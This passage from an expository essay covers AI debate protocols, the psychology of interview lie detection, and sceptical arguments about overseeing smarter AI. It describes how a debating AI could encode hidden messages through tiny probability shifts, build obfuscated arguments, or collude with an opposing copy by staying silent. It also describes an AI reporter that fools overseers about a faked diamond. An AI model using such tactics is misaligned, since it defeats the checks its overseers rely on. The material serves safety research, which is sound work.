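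The verifier collects r = 192d² log 100 judgments, where d is 150K, rounded up. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with the same constants. When K is 1, d is 150, and with the natural logarithm that the proof uses, r is about 19.9 million judgments for a single question. At one minute each, that is more than 160 years of full-time work. The verifier needs this many to detect when Alice's 75% is off by a sixth of a percentage point. When K is 10, r is about 2 billion.

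Even then, one debate guarantees only that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. A majority verdict over several debates is more reliable, but it takes roughly 65 debates to bring both error rates below 5%, and more than a billion judgments if Bob stops each debate.

These constants are convenient for the proof but far from the best possible. With d = 10 and K = 1, the same argument still gives a true claim at least a 54% chance and a false one at most 49%, with about 88,000 judgments per challenge. The narrower margin requires about a thousand debates, so the total is still around 90 million judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It has different constants, which they advise readers to trust when in doubt.

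The theorem shows that human effort doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, but it doesn't give a workable budget for a real review. Most of that effort goes into measuring disagreement among raters very precisely. If every competent rater would give the same answer, the verifier can settle the challenge with a small, fixed number of judgments. But if a conclusion depends on every judgment in a long chain, K can grow with the number of steps. The protocol saves effort only if K stays well below the square root of the number of steps.

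The honest agents need even more samples than the verifier. For a task of 1,000 steps, they draw about 50 million samples per step in the proof. These would come from their own knowledge of how people judge, so the theorem assumes that they can predict human raters almost perfectly.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) leaves human disagreement aside and counts the bits a judge must read. It represents the task as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number and then three bits: Alice's output for that gate and the gate's two inputs.

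For a circuit of s gates, this comes to at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. No method can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 when n is a million. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits. The paper also proves that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can settle efficiently.

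The judge has less work to do because the agents do more. In the trillion-gate example, Alice writes a trillion bits and Bob has to find the bad one. In the model, both have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how many bits a judge would need if the agents had realistic limits, or if some steps required human judgment, where a single bit could stand for an opinion that takes a lawyer a day to write.

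### Flaws that neither side can find

All these results need an honest Bob who can locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates between people in which the honest debater often could not find it.

Barnes and Christiano tested the debate rules and tried to fix whatever a dishonest debater could exploit. Some debaters were evasive, so the rules required both sides to state explicit claims. Others changed the meaning of a word partway through, so the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the original statement. If every claim was true but the whole was misleading, the opponent could make that the subject of the debate. They found no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither the liar nor the honest opponent can locate.

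Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so Bob knows that this one does. Alice says that it has none. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but Bob can't tell which. If he could reliably tell each time she split the range again, he could find a factor by the same halving that led to invoice 803, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible. Bob therefore knows that there is a flaw but has no practical way to find it, whereas in the invoice dispute he could add up each half himself.

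Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them, so his failure to find one proves little. They were more troubled by physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They thought that for every physics question they studied, a debater could construct a false argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one.

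The method is fairly general. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound natural and be one that would support her answer. She then defends it with further subclaims of the same kind. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has gathered enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion. She doesn't know which assumptions are false, so cross-examining her can't reveal them.

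Honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments as trees of subclaims. With less than half of each tree filled in, both already had about 30 parts in some places and required the judge to be at least 99% confident about many small points. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument has a mistake in it somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say of a false argument. If the judge checks a few steps at random, they will almost always be correct, whether the argument is honest or false.

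Barnes and Christiano had expected debate to verify arguments far too long for anyone to write down, as the PSPACE theorem allows. They came to think that, with realistic agents, a judge could trust only conclusions whose full supporting argument the agents could produce and check. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by having Alice carry out every step.

The limit excludes much of what experts know. An engineer who has seen hundreds of similar designs may be rightly 90% sure that a new one will fail, but have no step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow.

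### Making the liar locate the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) frees Bob from the search. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick one subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the final one. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

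Suppose a false argument needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither agent knows which. Bob says this and gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 points if the subclaim is true, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer gains anything from an error she can't locate.

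But a dishonest Bob can say exactly the same about a true argument. If all 100 subclaims are true, an honest Alice can show only that each of his figures is one point too low, and her reward for being right is close to zero. The guarantee therefore covers only true arguments that are stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times the chance of error in each subclaim. For the chain of 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that a drug works if most studies support it, and that two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

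Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability for completeness but not for soundness. An honest Bob can withstand any false argument, stable or not, but a true argument that is too fragile will lose. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense because one false line invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

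The theorem has other limits. It guarantees good results only on average over many questions, so any single verdict may be wrong. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the general result is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers. This shows that a good strategy exists, but developers would still have to find it by training.

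The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version, which defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Random checks inside a debate

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue.

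Suppose a conclusion is true exactly when most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Even if Bob has no idea where the errors are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have a better than one in four chance of finding a wrong one. But if Alice counts only 50, a single wrong paper could overturn the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out, even though Alice may be right.

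At each level of the argument, Bob's chance of staying on the trail of the lie is at least 1/ρ, so over d levels it is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, and 191 debates bring the chance of missing it below 5%. That is far less work than checking the full argument, which has 970,299 claims at the bottom if every claim splits into 99 parts. But the number of debates needed grows quickly with depth. With ten levels, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie in each debate is only 1/4¹⁰, which is less than one in a million.

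Li and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for every individual question, and that honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the other does. Both results improve on prover-estimator debate. They also prove that a protocol that treats human judgment as a black box cannot use substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions. A method that uses substantially fewer for the same problems will therefore have to assume something about how human judgment works.

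They argue that fragile conclusions based on fuzzy human judgments deserve suspicion anyway. Chen and colleagues defended robust computations on similar grounds. The contract that one clause can ruin is again the hard case, and doubly-efficient debate suits it better because an opponent who can read all 1,000 clauses can name the bad one.

### Equal strength and no collusion

Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if she is much stronger, she may tell lies that he can't refute. They propose using the same model for both roles, and holding two debates with the speaking order reversed if going first or second turns out to be an advantage. They also suggest letting each agent see the other's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it works. This should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though Bob might still be unable to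 convince the judge. But two copies of one model share the same blind spots, so Bob will probably miss Alice's honest mistakes.

Collusion is harder to rule out. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because the agents could agree on a consistent lie and share the reward. Making one agent's win the other's loss removes that incentive within the game, but it doesn't help if the agents care more about some common aim than about winning, or if one of them can tamper with the scoring so that both always win.

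Two agents could collude without coordinating a story. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the verifier consults people only if Bob stops the debate, so Bob can get a false result accepted by staying silent. After training, the plan is to use no human judges and to trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Cross-examination relies on copies that cannot communicate, but two copies of one model may make the same choice without communicating. A developer could audit some unchallenged steps at random, but would again be searching for one bad clause among a thousand.

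### What a correct verdict leaves uncontrolled

Even when both agents play as intended and the judge reaches the right verdict, Alice usually has several true arguments that would win, and the rules let her choose among them. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is unsafe, and Alice proves it, but she chooses evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge then forms a view on a second question that no one debated and Bob had no reason to contest.

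To measure this effect, Holland and colleagues return to the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice states a probability at each step. She encodes a hidden yes-or-no message by raising every probability slightly for yes and lowering every probability by the same amount for no. When K is 1, she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400 and keep her win rate within about 1.4 percentage points of an unbiased Alice's. Each shift is too small for an honest Bob to challenge successfully, but over many steps the shifts add up to a readable signal.

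At these constants the signal is faint. The information the theorem guarantees grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so it becomes substantial only after several million steps. The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem because, in ordinary language, Alice can choose her evidence, its order and its wording. This gives her far more room than changing the fourth decimal place of a probability does.

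As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. A small bias that always points the same way is easier to detect in a longer run. An unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Detecting a shift of 1/2,400 takes a run of at least 256 steps, and the verifier has to collect human judgments on all of them. The check would also miss an Alice who raised some probabilities and lowered others according to a prearranged code, because the shifts would cancel in the average.

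## The third view: good questioning makes liars give themselves away

A detective can seldom turn a suspect's story into algebra or call on a second suspect who has every reason to expose the first. Psychologists who study interviewing, including Aldert Vrij, Pär Anders Granhag, Maria Hartwig and Leif Strömwall, think the detective can still do well by asking questions that liars and truthful people handle differently. Their evidence comes mostly from experiments in which volunteers are told to lie, often about a staged theft.

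### Watching people for signs of lying

These researchers wanted to improve on people's poor record at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the findings of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

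Across 108 studies, professionals such as detectives and judges were no more accurate than students at detecting lies, and neither experience nor confidence correlated with accuracy. In one of Hartwig's experiments, 30 investigators with an average of almost 22 years in the police questioned mock suspects in whatever way they liked. They reached the right verdict 17 times out of 30. They got the same score when they watched a colleague's interrogation on video, so asking their own questions did not improve their accuracy.

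But liars don't behave very differently from anyone else. Psychologists measure such differences with an effect size, d, which is the gap between the average liar and the average truthful person divided by the typical spread within each group. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median d of 0.10 across 88 behaviours. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen liar would show more of the telltale behaviour than a randomly chosen truthful person about 53% of the time. The most common belief about liars worldwide, that they avoid eye contact, is false. Simulations by Timothy Luke in 2019 showed that, with a slight bias towards publishing positive results, the research record would look much as it does even if no one could spot a lie from behaviour at all.

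Researchers who study interviewing concluded that the interviewer has to create a difference between how liars and truthful people respond. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) starts from what each kind of suspect worries about. Because liars know something that would settle the matter if the interviewer found out, they avoid incriminating facts and keep their stories simple, partly so that they won't contradict themselves in a later interview. Truthful people worry that the interviewer won't learn or believe what they know, so they tend to talk more freely. In one of Hartwig's studies, about 60% of liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 38% of truthful suspects. The most common strategy among truthful suspects was to describe events as they happened.

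### An interview in which the evidence comes last

Granhag and Hartwig's technique, the strategic use of evidence, exploits the liar's wish to avoid incriminating facts. The interviewer hides what the police already know until the suspect has committed to an account.

Here is an invented interview modelled on their experiments. Someone has stolen money from a briefcase in a shop. The interviewer knows that a witness saw the suspect in the shop and that the suspect's fingerprints are on the briefcase. But an innocent customer could have moved the briefcase to reach something behind it, so this evidence can't show who took the money.

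| The interviewer asks | An innocent suspect | A guilty suspect |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do this afternoon? | Mentions the shop and having to move a briefcase | Describes a walk through town and leaves out the shop |
| Which shops did you go into? | Names the shop | Names only a bookshop |
| Did you see a briefcase anywhere? | Yes, in front of a box | No |
| Have you handled anyone else's bag or briefcase this week? | Only that one | No |
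| A witness saw you in the shop. How do you explain that? | Has already explained it | Now remembers looking in for a minute |
| Your fingerprints are on the briefcase. How did they get there? | Has already explained it | Must have brushed against it |

The first question is open, so the suspect can volunteer the facts. The next two move closer to the evidence without revealing that it exists. The question about other people's bags rules out an excuse that a guilty suspect might want later. By the time the interviewer mentions the witness, the guilty suspect's account already contradicts both pieces of evidence, and each new explanation contradicts what he said before. If the interviewer had started with the fingerprints, the guilty suspect could have said that he had moved the briefcase out of the way, and the two suspects would have told the same story.

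The sumcheck protocol also works only if the liar commits to an answer before learning what the verifier will check. The detective's version is weaker because a thief knows where he has been and can guess what traces he left, whereas a prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

Interviewers can also release the evidence gradually. *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) compared early disclosure with two versions of the technique, one that saves the evidence for late in the interview and one that reveals it in steps. In an example of the steps from Vrij and colleagues, the interviewer begins by saying that the police have information that the suspect recently visited the central station. Eventually the interviewer says that cameras recorded the suspect taking a package from a deposit box there at 7.30 p.m. on 24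 August. A liar who adjusts the story at each step ends up telling several different versions. According to Vrij and colleagues, moving from vague to precise evidence separates liars from truthful suspects best.

### Does late disclosure work?

In an early test, Hartwig and her colleagues had 64 students either steal money from a briefcase in a shop or touch the briefcase during a harmless errand. Another 128 students watched recordings of these suspects being interviewed. They judged 42% of suspects correctly when the interviewer had disclosed the evidence at the start, and 61% when the interviewer had kept it until the end. With late disclosure, they caught 68% of the lies but recognised only 54% of the truths.

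The best-known result comes from a study that Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and Ola Kronkvist published in 2006. Each of 82 police trainees read a short case file and then questioned one mock suspect. Half of the trainees had first spent about three hours learning to plan their questions around the evidence and hold it back. The trained group judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly (85%), compared with 23 of 41 (56%) in the untrained group. Trained interviewers caught 18 of 21 liars and believed 17 of 20 truthful suspects. Of the liars who faced a trained interviewer, 42% thought they had got away with it, but only 14% had.

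The training covered both how to ask questions and what to look for in the answers, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The case files also accurately described traces that the suspects had left. A detective may have no such evidence, or may have a witness who saw someone else. An honest suspect would contradict that witness and could be mistaken for a liar.

Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies, which found that truthful suspects' statements matched the evidence better than liars' statements did (d = 1.06). This is a very large effect for lie detection, and it means that a randomly chosen truthful suspect's account would fit the evidence better than a randomly chosen liar's about 77% of the time. However, Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research comes from the groups around Granhag and Hartwig, who developed the technique.

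In *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique*, Luke and colleagues (2015) told some guilty suspects beforehand which tactics the interviewer would probably use. These suspects were slightly more forthcoming than uninformed guilty suspects, but less so than innocent ones. To be safe, they would have had to volunteer that they were at the scene before anyone accused them of it, which can feel risky.

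A more calculating liar might admit everything the evidence could show and deny only the theft. The interviewer would then find no contradiction, but would learn several true facts that the liar would have preferred to hide. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (Luke and Granhag, 2023) makes such admissions the goal. The interviewer challenges discrepancies between the suspect's story and the evidence as they come up, hoping the suspect will decide that holding back looks guilty and start to talk. This version may be more useful to someone who wants reliable information more than a verdict on the speaker.

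### Asking for details that someone can check

An interviewer who has no evidence can ask the suspect to supply some. Listeners tend to believe detailed stories, so liars want to include details, but they also fear that someone will check them. They can deal with both concerns by giving details that no one can check. A liar might describe the taste of the coffee and the people walking past, while a truthful person might mention paying by card and sitting with a named colleague.

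In the verifiability approach, the interviewer asks for details that can be checked, such as witnesses, receipts, camera footage or phone calls. Vrij and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which truthful people gave more checkable details than liars, with an effect size of 0.42. This rose to 0.80 when interviewers had explicitly asked for such details. At these effect sizes, a random truthful person would give more checkable details than a random liar about 62% of the time without the request and 71% with it.

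A second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), also supports the approach, but the effect was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. That is worrying because real liars usually have one. The scores also count checkable details, whether or not anyone checks them. A liar can raise the score by inventing a card payment, and the lie is exposed only if the interviewer looks up the payment.

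Verschuere and colleagues tried a much simpler method. In nine studies, they asked people to consider only one feature of a statement, usually how detailed it was. In two of the studies, judges who could use any cue did no better than chance (50% and 52% accuracy). Ratings of detail or checkability alone classified 65% to 70% of the statements correctly. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, rated each story's detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone whose story scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the truthful people and 67% of the liars. Judges did worse when they considered several cues at once, even when detail was one of them.

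A rule this simple is also easy to beat, particularly if liars leave out details by choice. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests they do. Truthful participants and liars went on the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewers asked only what the participants had done, so the liars could have told the truth throughout. They still gave fewer details, and the effort of invention can't explain the difference because they had nothing to make up. A liar who understood that detail is persuasive could provide more of it.

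Researchers have looked for features that are more informative than the amount of detail. One is the complication, a detail that makes a story messier, such as two friends missing each other because they waited at different entrances. To draw out complications, an interviewer may play a recording of someone giving a very detailed account of an unrelated event, which shows truthful people how much they are expected to say. But Neequaye (2025) warns in *Reproducibility in lie detection research* that coders have a lot of freedom in scoring such features, which can produce false positives.

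### Making the liar think harder

Other techniques rely on the liar's mental limits. People who plan to lie rehearse their answers, but they can't rehearse answers to questions they didn't foresee. An interviewer can therefore mix expected questions with unexpected ones, such as where everyone in a restaurant sat relative to the front door. A truthful person can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent something on the spot.

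Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, tested this on false identities. Thirty students had five minutes to memorise an invented person's name, date of birth, address and similar details, while another thirty answered as themselves. The interviewer asked each student expected and unexpected questions about identity, along with control questions that everyone had to answer truthfully. The liars took longer to answer and made more errors on both kinds of identity question. A machine-learning program that used the response times and errors told the two groups apart with 98% accuracy.

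That figure comes from a study of 60 students, and the liars had only five minutes to prepare and no reward for success. Someone who had used a false identity for years would know the answers to many of the unexpected questions. The delay also depends on how long the liar needs to work out an answer, so a liar who thinks fast enough would show no delay.

Interviewers can also make an interview more mentally demanding, on the theory that lying already takes more effort than telling the truth. A liar has to suppress what happened, keep the invented version consistent, and watch whether the interviewer believes it. If the interviewer asks for the story in reverse order, or has the suspect remember a car's number plate while talking, a liar should run out of attention before a truthful person does. In an early experiment by Vrij's team, observers caught 60% of the lies suspects told in reverse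 order, compared with 42% of those told in the normal order.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of added load, unexpected questions and techniques that encourage people to say more. In 14 of the studies, researchers had compared such methods directly with a standard interview:

| | New techniques | Standard interview |
|---|---|---|
| Truths recognised | 67% | 57% |
| Lies recognised | 67% | 47% |
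| Overall accuracy | 71% | 56% |

An overall accuracy of 71% can't be an average of 67% and 67%, so the three rows must draw on different sets of results. In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) object that the analysis mixed different kinds of outcome and relied on unusual control groups and unreliable data. When they separated human judgments from statistical classification, they found a much smaller advantage.

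Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, looked only at how accurately people judged whether someone was lying. Average accuracy was 60%, which fell to 55% after a correction for publication bias. The corrected figure has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 61%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Observers who knew which cues to look for reached 76%, compared with 52% for those who did not. As in Hartwig's experiments, good questions seem to help mainly when the listener knows what to listen for. Mac Giolla and Luke remain optimistic, but they note that results vary considerably between studies and that few researchers have tested what happens when liars use countermeasures.

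Asking people to tell events in reverse has had the worst results. Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015), in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, asked 19 students to plan a trip to a library. Nine were going to find some reference materials, and ten were going to steal them and needed a cover story. A researcher stopped the students on the way, and an interviewer asked about their plans in normal or reverse order. When 145 people watched videos of the interviews, reverse order lowered the share of truthful students they recognised from 47% to 37%. The share of liars they caught rose from 36% to 40%, which could be due to chance.

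Fenn and colleagues suggest that imagining the future is hard even for honest people, so the added load made truthful students look like liars. But only four truthful students described their plans in reverse, so the result may reflect those four students more than the method.

The technique's value for past events is also in doubt. Laure Brimbal and colleagues found no benefit from it in 2023. Vrij's team replied that earlier experiments had shown a benefit, but agreed that the accuracy rates were too low to justify teaching reverse order to police. Across 21 reaction-time experiments with 792 participants, added mental load narrowed the gap in speed between lies and truths, because it slowed down the people telling the truth.

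In *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye (2022) reviewed 24 publications and found a more basic problem. Researchers reuse the same justifications for the theory, but unsystematically and in ambiguous terms, so it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

### Liars who are easy to believe

The liars in these experiments are ordinary people, but an interrogator facing a more capable respondent needs to know about unusually good liars. The nearest human evidence comes from studies that compare differences among liars with differences among judges. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), German participants judged videos of the same ten speakers and were right 55.7% of the time. A participant's accuracy on some videos barely predicted their accuracy on others, so the study found no sign of a stable skill at catching liars. But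 some speakers were consistently easier to catch than others, and some consistently looked more honest whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo had found the same pattern earlier.

The accuracy of an interrogator who relies on impressions therefore depends largely on who is talking. Such an interrogator could face a better liar at any time, and replacing them with a better judge would be hard. The liars in Fenn and colleagues' study may have been better than most. Observers rated them as more confident and convincing than the truthful students, and judged both groups correctly less than half the time.

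It is much less clear that intelligence makes someone a better liar. *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load* (Brennan and Hutchison, 2026) tested the prediction that people who control their attention well are better at escaping detection when lying under high load. Attentional control correlated with response times during lies but not with escaping detection, and added load had no measurable effect. This is mild evidence against the idea that mental ability makes a liar convincing. But differences in attention among human volunteers are a poor guide to interrogations in which the respondent is far more capable than the interrogator in every way.

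### Pressure on the innocent

Poor questioning can do more harm than a wrong verdict, because it can lead an honest person to say something false. The best-known American interrogation manual, by Fred Inbau, John Reid and their co-authors, tells investigators to assess a suspect's honesty partly from posture and eye contact. If the suspect seems guilty, the investigator follows nine steps to wear down denial. In one step, the investigator offers a choice between two explanations that are both confessions, such as whether the suspect spent the stolen money on drink and drugs or needed it for his family. The manual also allows deception, such as the use of a thick case folder filled with blank paper.

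Research on lie detection suggests that many innocent people would fail the initial assessment, since the investigator is doing little better than guessing at that point. Some of them will then confess. In a 1996 experiment, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None had pressed it, but an accomplice of the researchers claimed to have seen some of them do it. Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession.

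Police may not need this pressure. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act brought mandatory recording and new rules to British police interviews in 1986. Researchers counted 165 persuasive tactics in 60 interviews in 1979 and 42 in 68 interviews in 1986. One large study before the change found that 61% of suspects confessed or made some admission, and a later one found 59%. Other studies after the change found 46% and 55%, but they included more serious cases, in which fewer suspects confess anyway. In a Swedish study, murderers and sexual offenders reported more admissions when the police had treated them humanely and more denials when the police had been domineering. This is only a correlation, and the police may have been harsher with suspects who denied everything.

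In the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer withholds true facts but doesn't need to threaten suspects or invent evidence. The technique still produces false alarms. Hartwig's trained interviewers wrongly disbelieved 3 of 20 truthful suspects. Where liars are rare, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the liars caught. A contradiction with the evidence is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but not to start pressing for a confession.

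### Which techniques should survive a smarter liar?

None of these experiments paired an interviewer with a far more capable respondent, so any answer is an inference from why each technique works on people.

| Technique | Weakness it exploits | What a far more capable liar could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse order and extra tasks | Lying uses up attention | Handle the extra work easily |
| Unexpected questions | The liar has no answer ready | Work out a consistent answer at once |
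| Judging the amount of detail | Liars keep their stories short | Supply as much detail as an honest person |
| Asking for checkable details | Liars fear a check | Surround the lie with true details |
| Withholding evidence | The liar doesn't know what the interviewer has | Guess what evidence exists and admit whatever it could show |

Adding cognitive load, asking unexpected questions and judging the detail in answers all depend on limits in the liar's attention, preparation or understanding of the interviewer. These methods should stop working as the gap in ability grows, and could even become misleading. If honest respondents struggle with a question that a clever liar finds easy, the interviewer will believe the liar and doubt the honest respondents.

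Evidence that the interrogator holds or can look up should last longer. A thief can't deduce for certain whether a camera was running, however intelligent he is, and the interrogator can check a claimed card payment against the bank's records. A liar who wants to be safe has to tell a story that fits everything the interrogator might know, which rules out many lies before the questioning begins. This protection depends on the liar being unable to see the evidence or tamper with it. Of the four kinds of capability gap, the ability to predict the interrogator probably weakens it most, because a liar who can guess what the evidence is can invent a story that fits it.

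Evidence also constrains only the claims it bears on. Once the thief in the shop has admitted being there and moving the briefcase, he only has to deny the theft, and neither the witness nor the fingerprints can contradict that denial.

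## The sceptical view: a smarter liar may leave nothing to find

A thief who admits everything except the theft has in effect worked out what the interviewer can check. Sceptics imagine a respondent that can always do this. For any answer it might give, it can predict whether the interrogator would believe that answer and how the interrogator would test it. If some false answer would pass, the respondent can find it.

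A sound procedure, such as the sumcheck protocol, would still stop a smarter liar. Sceptics can accept the mathematics but doubt that such procedures exist for the questions that matter most.

### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky makes this case in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to end in catastrophe. He argues that a system smarter than people in some field will consider options they would never think of. People also only partly understand the world its plans would act on, so they can't tell what a plan will do by reading it. They could check a plan simple enough to follow completely, but he thinks no such plan would be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. He adds that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead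 people, even about how capable it is.

He adds that such a system could learn from much less evidence than people need. In theory, one bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty yes-or-no observations could be enough to pick out one possibility in a million. Each question in an interrogation reveals something, as when a detective asks about briefcases, so a respondent that learns this quickly might soon work out what evidence the interrogator has.

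The claim that people can't check a smarter system's work is too strong as a general rule. Freivalds' test is one counterexample, and anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to confirm a factorisation they could never have found. The claim is more convincing for an economic policy, where no short test covers all the effects. Yudkowsky also doesn't say in his arguments how large the gap in ability has to be before checking fails.

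### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a similar worry more precise. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake while the footage still looks perfect.

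If the AI correctly predicts footage of a fake diamond, its calculations presumably contain the information that the diamond is fake. So the owner adds a second output, called the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions about the vault. People train it on cases simple enough that they know the right answers.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

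| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps a thief out | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, both reporters give the right answer, so there is nothing to correct. Training can't correct the human simulator in the third case, because people would label that case wrongly too. If people made some mistakes in their labels, the human simulator would score better than the other reporter, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

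Follow-up questions don't help if a person judges the answers by how plausible they are, because the human simulator will describe the diamond's weight and sparkle exactly as that person expects. Ordinary training could produce such a simulator even if it has no motive to deceive anyone.

Christiano and colleagues propose several repairs and look for a way each could fail. In one repair, a person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets some training questions wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 flaws gets them right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

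AI assistants trained by debate or a similar method might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work as intended. Even then, teaching people might take far too many resources. Learning to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than learning to explain the folding, so human understanding might not keep up with the AI's predictions. People could instead adopt the AI's own model of the world, but it might contain nothing that they recognise as a diamond or a thief.

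Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They choose this standard because methods that rely on AI being unable to outsmart people "may break down very rapidly" once it can. Their argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary training produces human simulators, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter it would produce. They saw no insurmountable obstacle and hoped to find training methods that favour the direct translator, an option a detective lacks because he can't retrain a suspect.

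### When talk is cheap

Economists have a formal version of the sceptical argument in which neither side has to be cleverer than the other. They call it "cheap talk" when a speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth.

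In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard example, which uses a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a repair takes between 0 and 100 days, all equally likely, and only the specialist knows how many. The manager wants to pay for exactly the days needed, and the specialist wants to be paid for 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the days paid for and the days it wants paid for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 10 extra days give the specialist a bias of 0.1.

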